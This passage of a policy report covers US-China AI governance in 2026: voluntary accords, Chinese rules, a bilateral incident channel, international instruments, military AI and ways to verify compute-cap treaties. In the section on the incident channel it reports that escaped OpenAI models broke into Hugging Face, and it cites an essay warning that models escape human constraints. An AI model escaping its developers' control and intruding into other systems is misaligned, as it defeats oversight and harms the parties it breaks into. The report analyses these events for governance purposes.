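Two weeks later Trump brought the companies to the White House to sign a one-page safety accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. It mentions possible future laws, and the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's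 *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Trump accepted that companies need outside checks despite the fear of China, though that fear may help explain why he left the checks voluntary.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence". If Congress adopts the term, as he has asked, it will be awkward to write a law that restricts superintelligence without also restricting ordinary software.

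In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, argued that the precursor list would criminalise AI that already exists. The bill is the clearest case of the unilateral restraint that critics fear, because an American ban can't bind Chinese laboratories.

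In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. It would still apply only to American developers, but it targets the one process that might make a lead of months permanent. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which improves the chances of passing some AI law, though they will probably need Trump's signature.

### Whether China regulates less

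China has had binding rules on AI services for longer than the United States. Since 2022 it has required companies to register recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion. Since August 2023, chatbots with that kind of influence have needed a security assessment and registration before companies offer them to the public. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should test with at least 2,000 questions, and reviewers must find at least 90% of the answers in a random sample acceptable. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

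| | US federal government | China |
|---|---|---|
| Before a public chatbot launches | Voluntary review | Compulsory assessment and registration |
| Main purpose of the rules | National security | Control of content, social stability |
| Publicly known limits on training frontier models | None | None |
| General AI law | None | None, but officials promise to speed up legislation |

The claim that China will not accept the burden of regulation is wrong about products, but closer to the truth about the dangers that worry Amodei. Officials learn very little about whether a model would deceive its operators by testing it for politically unacceptable answers. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public, so a Chinese laboratory could train a dangerous system for its own use without breaking the rules.

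Chinese regulators have also given way to economic worries. The first draft of the 2023 rules, published that April, would have made companies guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. The final version required them only to take effective measures to improve it. The government included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but not for 2025.

On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. These standards could apply to training, which existing rules mostly leave alone. But the agency only announced an intention, and there is reason for caution because earlier intentions were not carried out.

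An essay published the same month in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Officials read *Qiushi* for signs of what they may safely say, so the essay could make it easier for them to propose limits on training. The essay doesn't impose any limits itself, and it may also serve China's diplomacy by presenting Beijing as the responsible power.

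### Rivalry or industry lobbying

Companies that dislike regulation have a strong incentive to cite competition with China, so a government that repeats their argument may be responding to its rival or to its donors. A government driven mainly by rivalry would protect frontier developers and deny China what it needs, even if American companies lost sales. One driven mainly by lobbying would do what influential companies want, whether or not it helps China.

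By this test, the January 2026 decision to consider selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China looks much more like commerce than rivalry. The administration gave up part of its strongest advantage over China, and Nvidia gained customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has dismissed AI risks as overblown, and his company profits as long as everyone keeps buying chips.

The refusal of September 2026 is harder to explain by lobbying alone, because several of the largest developers had just backed a slowdown. David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, called Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company wanted rules that would burden its newer competitors. He added that Anthropic needed nobody's permission to slow down. One company can slow down alone, but American antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree to do so without government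 support. The industry was also divided, so Trump could oppose Altman and Amodei and still side with part of it, including Huang and Sacks.

A race would exist even without China. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) blames the race on a handful of companies competing for customers and investors, and notes that Anthropic was winning that competition while it prepared to go public. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports him, because a team's country makes no difference in it. With four bitter rivals who know nothing of anyone's capability and µ at 1.5, the chance of disaster is about 63%. If one team is Chinese and the other three are American, the chance is still 50% after the Chinese team drops out.

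Appeals to rivalry with China can fail in Congress when it is clear what lawmakers would have to give up. In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz and others sought a years-long ban on state AI regulation, arguing in part that a patchwork of state laws would help China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure from a budget bill. That September, California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

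## What rival states have agreed about AI so far

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk regularly about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. According to the US government, they had also agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions. Neither had accepted any limit on the models it trains or publishes. There are also agreements among larger groups of countries, but the United States, China or both are usually missing from the more specific ones, and Iran and North Korea have joined hardly any.

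### The September incident channel

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Officials discussed AI in trade consultations just before Xi's visit to Washington that September (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). At those consultations, the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

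The United States and China have created a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits and agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published late on 25 September and quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Beijing confirmed both points the next day in almost the same words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two statements.

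The American and Chinese accounts differ over what to call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". But Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) calls the new bodies an AI dialogue and a channel for AI-related incidents. In its account of the leaders' November meeting, Xinhua's website (新华网) used the new term only when paraphrasing Trump. The difference matters mainly because it shows that an American account of what Xi accepted can go further than what Beijing will publish.

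| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on risks and benefits | Agreed, as an "SI" dialogue | Agreed, as an "AI" dialogue |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Humans involved in major military decisions | Agreed, according to the Treasury secretary | Not mentioned |
| AI to stay under human control | Mentioned in general terms | Xi called for it |

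*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written a few hours before the fact sheet came out, says the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The fact sheet didn't really change that, since it announces a decision to set up a channel but doesn't explain how it would work. Stan notes that the fact sheet doesn't define an incident, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Neither announcement names the offices that would send and receive alerts.

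OpenAI's escaped models broke into Hugging Face, and the incident shows why the threshold for warning other states matters. Washington could have treated the break-in as a domestic matter or warned Beijing that the same models might reach Chinese networks. A rule that covers only threats to national security leaves that choice to the government with the most reason to stay silent, because a warning would reveal that one of its laboratories had lost control of a model.

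Governments also depend on companies to tell them about incidents. No federal law requires an American developer to report an escaped model to the government, so American officials might have nothing to pass on to other governments until the company disclosed the escape publicly.

Berkowitz mentions comparisons with the Cold War "red telephone", which was a teleprinter link. The 1963 agreement that created it included a technical annex specifying the cable route and the equipment at each end, and the link was working ten weeks later. By contrast, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November, more than six weeks after the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still describing the AI channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

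Even a working line helps only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The September summit produced a plan for a separate memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Neither government has said which line an officer should use if a military AI system malfunctions.

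Despite these gaps, a channel could be valuable, partly because open weights make it more likely that the wrong party is blamed for an attack. If a criminal group used a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American electricity company, investigators might identify the model long before they identified the attackers, and American officials might suspect Beijing. A quick exchange of evidence could prevent misdirected retaliation, but only if the Americans believed what Beijing told them, which is doubtful when Chinese state hackers use the same models.

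### What the dialogue is for

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the dialogue's agenda in his November speech. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, wrote that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. So the United States wants to compare testing methods without creating a body that could require either country to use them.

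Xi's reported aims were broader. According to 新华网's account of the White House talks on 24 September, he said the two countries should jointly prevent the misuse of AI and should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other. The second point sounds like a complaint about American chip controls. If Beijing demands access to chips in return for progress on safety, the dialogue will become much harder, but there is no public evidence so far that it has done this. Its spokespeople have welcomed the talks, and The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) quotes one such statement.

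Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, doubts that the United States and China will do much together soon. She told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, was more hopeful. He saw the plans for contact between officials and militaries as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders getting along.

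Both governments had promised another exchange no later than November. Neither Chinese state account of the leaders' meeting that month mentions a session of the dialogue or progress on the channel.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said on CNBC that they had reached an understanding about military AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

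Bessent's own descriptions don't quite match. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Later in the interview he said "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Read literally, the first statement would cover a single drone choosing a target, while the last would cover the decision to start an air campaign and perhaps nothing after that.

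Beijing's published accounts do not mention any such understanding. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The fuller Chinese version from 新华网 lists an agreed action plan for stable relations but no military pledge.

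Bessent may have turned Xi's general remark into a specific promise. Or Xi may have made the promise privately and not wanted to publish a limit on his own armed forces. A statement from China's defence ministry, or a joint text, would settle the question.

Such a text has a good precedent. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their official accounts. The Lima statement was narrower than Bessent's but is much better evidence of agreement.

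Even if Xi agreed to everything Bessent described, the understanding might change very little. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how it would work. Nobody has defined "major" or "involved", so an officer who approves a computer's list of targets in seconds could count as involved. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so the United States gave up nothing it had claimed a right to do. The understanding would usefully rule out a machine that starts a war by itself, but neither government was openly planning to build one.

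### Plans for the Miami meeting

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami in mid-December. The known agenda items are about trade. The two sides have yet to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. No public plan for the meeting includes a new AI agreement.

The G20 itself is unlikely to produce one either, because the United States is the host and has asked the group not to govern AI, according to Stan. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump again opposed global AI rules while Xi called for U.S.-China coordination (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Progress is more likely through the action plan for stable relations. The incident channel would start to look credible if the plan named the offices that will run it or listed the events that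 trigger an alert.

### The UN's panel and Guterres's deadline

In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, creating two bodies that deal only with non-military AI and cannot make rules. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who summarise evidence without prescribing policy. The other is an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

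American opposition hardened after that. In February 2026, the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with China and the main European countries in favor and the United States and Paraguay against. American objections can't stop the panel from publishing, but they could reduce its access to evidence, since most of the leading closed models belong to American companies.

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, the day before the Trump-Xi talks, according to ABC News.

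Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* reported that on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. His second term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to do nearly all the work. The legal obstacle is larger because General Assembly resolutions don't bind states, and the United States and China can each veto binding Security Council decisions. Binding oversight would therefore need a treaty that both chose to join, and the United States already rejects anything that resembles global governance.

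### The Paris Call

President Macron recruited willing governments and companies for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

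Including companies in the Call is an advantage because a developer usually learns of an incident before any government does. An alert from OpenAI to Paris could in principle arrive sooner than one sent to Beijing through Washington. But the phrase "where appropriate" lets each signatory decide when to accept testing, and no Chinese company is known to have joined, although Chinese companies develop the strongest models that anyone can download.

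### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2026, 29 countries joined China's World AI Cooperation Organization as founding members. Cheung and Wang explain that it aims to close what Beijing calls the "intelligence gap" facing developing countries, and that it mainly provides access to models. They compare it with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded a decade earlier to offer development finance before Washington proposed an alternative.

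The comparison helps explain China's diplomacy, but the new organisation has less to offer members than the bank did. Countries had to deal with the bank to borrow from it, whereas Peru or Kenya can download Qwen without joining anything. The organisation will attract members mainly through training, computing power and easier access to Chinese technology that companies don't publish. Its stated aims are to spread AI, and Cheung and Wang give no indication that members must restrict dangerous models.

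### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and Israel signed on the first day. China, Iran and North Korea have not signed.

The Council of Europe's AI convention binds the states that ratify it, and takes effect after five have done so, including three of the Council's members. A state that has only signed it has very few obligations. The United States would normally need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify it.

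States that ratify must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI. They have more freedom over how to deal with private companies. The exceptions remove most of what matters to rivals:

- national defence is outside the convention altogether;
- a state need not apply it to activities that protect national security;
- it generally leaves out research and development on systems that nobody has yet put into use.

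An American laboratory could therefore train any model it liked even if the United States ratified the convention.

### Military AI

The United States led the first broad effort on military AI, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it announced in February 2023 and revised that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, including Israel, France and Germany, but China, Iran and North Korea have not. Endorsing states promise measures such as legal reviews, testing and ways to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, though the declaration isn't legally binding. An early draft included a call for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the revised version left this out.

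A separate series of summits, REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), began in The Hague in February 2023. The United States and China both endorsed its first call to action, which was very general, but stopped endorsing the texts as they became more specific. China did not endorse the Seoul "blueprint" of September 2024, though the United States did. At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, but China and the United States did not. The Dutch defence minister said there that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma over limits on military AI.

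The American change is clearest in UN votes on autonomous weapons. In December 2023, the General Assembly passed its first resolution on the subject by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and the United States voted in favour. In December 2025, a resolution calling for progress towards a future agreement passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States voted against it, along with Israel, Russia, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi. China and Iran abstained both times.

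China's abstentions leave it free to adjust its position. Beijing says it supports a ban on some fully autonomous weapons, but its definition covers only weapons that few armies would want, such as systems that nobody can stop once they start. It can therefore appear more willing than Washington to accept a ban without giving up any weapon it is likely to build.

UN General Assembly resolutions can't create a ban. Formal talks take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so the United States, Russia or Israel can block an agreement. Iran and North Korea are not parties to the convention, so a new protocol under it would not bind them.

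### Who has joined what

The table gives positions by instrument, and "Not reported" marks a gap. In particular, Cheung and Wang give the number of founding members of China's new organisation but don't name them. The latest autonomous weapons vote shown is from December 2025, and positions may have changed again in the Assembly's autumn 2026 session.

| Instrument | China | United States | Iran | North Korea | Israel | EU or main members |
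|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague call to action on military AI, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | France and Germany endorsed |
| US-led declaration on military AI, 2023 | Did not endorse | Launched it | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Endorsed | France and Germany endorsed |
| UN vote on autonomous weapons, 2023 | Abstained | For | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | France and Germany for |
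| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Not signed | Signed | Not signed | Not signed | Signed | EU signed |
| UN vote on autonomous weapons, 2025 | Abstained | Against | Abstained | Against | Against | France and Germany for; Poland abstained |
| Third military AI summit, 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | France and Germany endorsed |
| Vote on UN panel members, 2026 | For | Against | Did not oppose | Did not oppose | Did not oppose | France and Germany for |
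| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | Founder and host | Not reported as a member | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Not signed | Not signed | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | France signed |

Only the United States, Paraguay, Tunisia and Ukraine voted against the panel or abstained, so "did not oppose" means that a state either voted in favour or was absent.

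### Limits on development and open weights

Of these instruments, only the Council of Europe's convention is designed to place legally binding duties on states' use of AI. The Paris Call, the military declarations and the American account of Shenzhen rely on political promises. Much of the constraint on rivals comes from laws that one state imposes on another without its agreement, such as American chip controls.

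No agreement among the six powers limits how large a model anyone may train. The closest thing is a promise 16 AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and, in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu. Each company chooses its own thresholds, and nobody can penalise one that ignores them. The promise left Zhipu free to release GLM-5.3 later, despite the model's hacking ability.

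International texts that mention open models mostly encourage them. The UN's Global Digital Compact of September 2024 counts open AI models among the "digital public goods" that states want to promote, and resolution 79/325 puts their development on the agenda of the Global Dialogue. This language suits China, and developing countries also have good reason to want it, because without open models they would have to rent AI from foreign companies. A proposal to restrict the most dangerous releases would therefore meet resistance from many states outside the US-China rivalry.

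The exchange on testing that Bessent described could affect open weights sooner than any treaty. China's draft export controls would require a company to get an automatic licence before publishing the weights of a leading model. If American and Chinese testers shared methods for measuring what a model can do with its safeguards removed, Chinese officials could use them at the licensing stage, while a release can still be stopped. Washington might hesitate to share its best tests, because they would also help Chinese developers find where their models are weak at hacking and improve them.

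## Whether an AI safety agreement among rivals could be checked and enforced

Governments can exchange testing methods without checking up on each other. An agreement to hold back models or training runs would need checks, because a state that keeps its promise while a rival cheats may end up worse off than if nobody had signed. Whether such an agreement could work depends mostly on what it limits. Inspectors could find a data centre with 100,000 AI chips fairly easily but might miss one with 1,000, and they could not recall a model once it was published.

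### What the main proposals would limit

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model in 2024. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

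Miotti and Wasil proposed a compute cap in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty that borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, found that they generally set lower thresholds than legislation does.

A pact on red lines would limit what models can do instead of how much compute goes into them. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) calls for shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. For example, states could require developers to test how much a new model would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, and to fix any serious problem before wide release. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit abilities, but they use compute as a stand-in because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training.

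In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, reject a voluntary halt. They argue that armies want the abilities it would forbid, and that a treaty without verification would be unenforceable. They expect states to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any project that might dominate its rivals or escape control. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

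| | Training cap | Red lines and tests | Threat of sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research that makes training cheaper | Release or further development of models that fail agreed tests | Projects that a rival finds threatening |
| Who must join | The United States and China first, then nearly everyone | Every state with a developer near the frontier | Nobody signs, but each rival must be able to spy and attack |
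| What happens to a violator | Sanctions, then cyberattacks or military strikes | A halt to release; further penalties open to negotiation | Secret sabotage, open cyberattacks, then missiles |

Data centres are vulnerable, as the sabotage proposal claims. Iran, which is far weaker than China, damaged Amazon's sites in the Gulf with drones in March 2026. But deterrence also requires each side to know what to attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says stability depends on both visibility and the ability to carry out sabotage. A government that can't tell a decisive training run from an ordinary one might strike too late or hit the wrong building. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if AI projects became very hard to hack, the only deterrent left would be the threat of missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable.

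Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so their alternative to a treaty needs much of the same verification. The draft treaty also falls back on sabotage, because the United States and China would each have a veto on its governing council and could block penalties against themselves. If one cheated, the other would have to leave the treaty or attack.

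### Finding the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements. It concludes that finding hidden chips is the first task to become unmanageable as the compute limit falls.

New chips are much easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the special memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. They would also need access to Chinese factories, since China is building its own supply chain.

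Existing chips are scattered, and the draft treaty would give members 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000, into declared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but has identified the buildings housing only 15% of them. Intelligence agencies can surely do better, since Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones.

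A site too small for satellites to find could still do a lot of computing. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ operations in 12 days. A site with 10,000 would need about four months to reach 10²⁶, the level at which China's draft export controls begin, and more than three years to reach 10²⁷. Satellites could therefore help a great deal in enforcing a limit of 10²⁷, but very little in enforcing the draft treaty's limit.

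Checking compliance also gets harder each year as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds annually. At that rate, after three years 16 chips could do what now takes more than 400. They would therefore ban research into more efficient training, but a few people with ordinary computers could do some of it in secret.

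### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing without seeing the owner's models or customers' data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to do this. Security features inside the chips could record their activity. Inspectors could also tap the cables between chips or install power meters. The other methods rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff.

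Inspectors could combine several of these to check a training run:

1. The operator declares the code, the data and the amount of compute, and hands over digital fingerprints that would reveal any later change.
2. Taps and meters record activity while the chips run.
3. Inspectors pick stretches of the run at random, repeat them on a small cluster that both sides trust, and compare the results.
4. They add up all declared work and compare it with what the data centre could have done.

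Suppose an operator divides a training run into 1,000 stretches and falsely reports 10 of them. Inspectors who repeated 100 stretches at random would catch at least one false report about 65% of the time, and repeating 300 would raise that to about 97%. But this checks only the run that the operator declared. To rule out a second, secret run, inspectors need to account for all the computing done in the data centre. If their meters left 5% of the work in a 100,000-chip data centre unexplained, the operator could hide the work of 5,000 chips. Those chips could pass 10²⁴ operations in under three days, though they would need nearly eight months to reach 10²⁶.

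Researchers have begun to test ways to check compliance. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a meter outside the chips can detect training hidden in work the operator declared as inference (running a finished model). The result covers synchronous training, in which the chips work in step, so a cheat might try a less regular method. A dataset cited in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) records the current drawn by Nvidia H200 chips, including during hidden training. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a cluster's network traffic for later checking, but leaves open how to decide whether the recorded work was allowed.

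In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware firm Amodo describes its pilot, which combines network taps with repeated computations on a rack of H200s. Amodo sells this kind of engineering, so it has a commercial reason to be optimistic. The start-up Lucid Computing is running a test on H100 servers in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the safeguards and publishes both its failures and its successes. Testing by independent attackers is the right way to find out whether the methods work.

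| Task | Usable in late 2026 | Prototype or design | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking new chips | Factory and sales records | Chips that report their location | A system that covers Chinese factories too |
| Finding existing chips | Satellites, for large sites; informants | Public catalogues of data centres | A reliable way to find sites with under 1,000 chips |
| Telling training from inference | Inspectors on site; switching chips off | Power meters, network taps | Proof that they withstand a determined state |
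| Checking a declared run | Review of code and data | Repeating samples of the work | Test clusters that both rivals trust |
| Checking what a finished model does | Companies' own monitoring | Devices that record traffic | A method that rivals would accept |

Baker and colleagues expect states could get around the technical methods until much more research is done. Scher and colleagues thought in late 2025 that secure features inside chips were two to five years away. Until then, their proposed treaty would depend on giving inspectors continuous access and turning off chips when inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing.

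The largest gap may turn out to be in checking finished models. Scher and colleagues considered this gap tolerable because the models of August 2025 didn't seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. A year later, Amodei warned that AI had begun to speed up its own development. If a finished model can do AI research, a data centre may bring superintelligence closer without training anything, and a meter that distinguishes training from inference will not detect this.

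### Inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers

Under the draft treaty, members could request an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of approval. An operator could delete a model in that time but would struggle to remove 10,000 chips unseen. The larger weakness is that the governing council must approve each inspection unanimously, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, but the other side still wouldn't know what was inside.

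The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger rule, under which an inspection requested by a member goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. Even so, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, which suggests that governments are reluctant to accuse each other formally even when they have the right.

Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers could start helping to check an agreement immediately. National intelligence helped the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, investigate Iran's undeclared enrichment. The draft treaty would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Baker and colleagues point out that the value of whistleblowers depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A frontier project needs hundreds of skilled people, any of whom might report a violation,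 but a small project inside a military base needs far fewer. An engineer in China or North Korea would also take an enormous risk by reporting such a project.

### What a treaty could do about open weights

Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using models already released. Their limit on further training is meant to prevent large improvements to those models, but it would not prevent people from removing their safeguards. The House committees estimated the cost of removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model at $4,400. At $2.50 an hour for an H100, that buys roughly 6 × 10²¹ operations, about a sixteenth of the limit and too little even to require a report.

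The draft does more to control where people run the largest models. It requires monitoring of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory. The compressed weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up 1,400 gigabytes, so anyone who wanted to hold them entirely in chip memory would need a declared site. GLM-5.2 fits on three H200s, which are too few to require monitoring under this rule.

A ban on new releases would require three things that are not yet all in place. States would have to agree on a test for whether a model is too dangerous to publish, and run it with the model's safeguards removed. Every country with a capable developer would need the legal power to stop publication. China's draft licensing system could provide that power, but the United States has no equivalent. Developers would also have to protect unpublished weights from theft, and OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly can't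 yet protect theirs from skilled government hackers.

Publishing a model in violation of a ban would be very easy to detect, because it is a public act, but impossible to undo. An arms treaty can survive the discovery of one hidden missile because inspectors can destroy it, but a single leak would permanently defeat a ban for that model. Secret transfers would be hard to detect, since satellites would not reveal Beijing giving Tehran a model on a hard disk.

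*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that model weights resemble encryption more than centrifuges, and that closing access would only move the danger somewhere less visible. The history of American export controls gives this some support. The United States restricted the export of strong encryption as a munition until 1996, but the encryption program PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. The comparison is limited, however, because one programmer wrote the first version of PGP, while a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train. If two companies agreed to withhold such a model, few others could replace it quickly. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, it would take about four years for the compute needed to reproduce a 10²⁶ FLOP model to fall to 10²⁴ FLOP.

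A permanent ban is therefore unrealistic, but a temporary hold on the most dangerous releases might work. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness, with wider release for models that developers have shown to be safe. If the United States, China and Europe all applied such tiers, defenders could gain months to repair software before attackers could download a new hacking model. Chinese companies would want something in return, since publishing helps them cope with a chip shortage. Washington could offer them more chips, but it would give up part of the advantage its export controls protect.

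### Which states would have to join

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. So the two countries could start an agreement but could not sustain it alone.

The rivals would need the chip suppliers Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands to join early, because they matter more to this kind of treaty than most states with larger armies. China doesn't recognise Taiwan as a state, but there is a precedent for including it. Taiwan has said it considers itself bound by the principles of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it accepts International Atomic Energy Agency inspections through an arrangement with the United States. The rest of Europe would also have to join,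 because of its data centres and the French AI developer Mistral.

Limited chip supply might not stop North Korea or Iran from training a large model, because smugglers could plausibly bring in enough chips. On the same assumptions as before, training a model with 10²⁶ operations in a year takes about 3,200 H100s, which is less than 0.02% of the world's leading AI chips. They would use about 3 megawatts and cost around $100 million. North Korea could probably afford that, since the FBI blames it for the $6.3 billion theft from Binance in October 2026. However, developers also need chips for experiments, and neither country has shown that it has the engineers or data to train a leading model.

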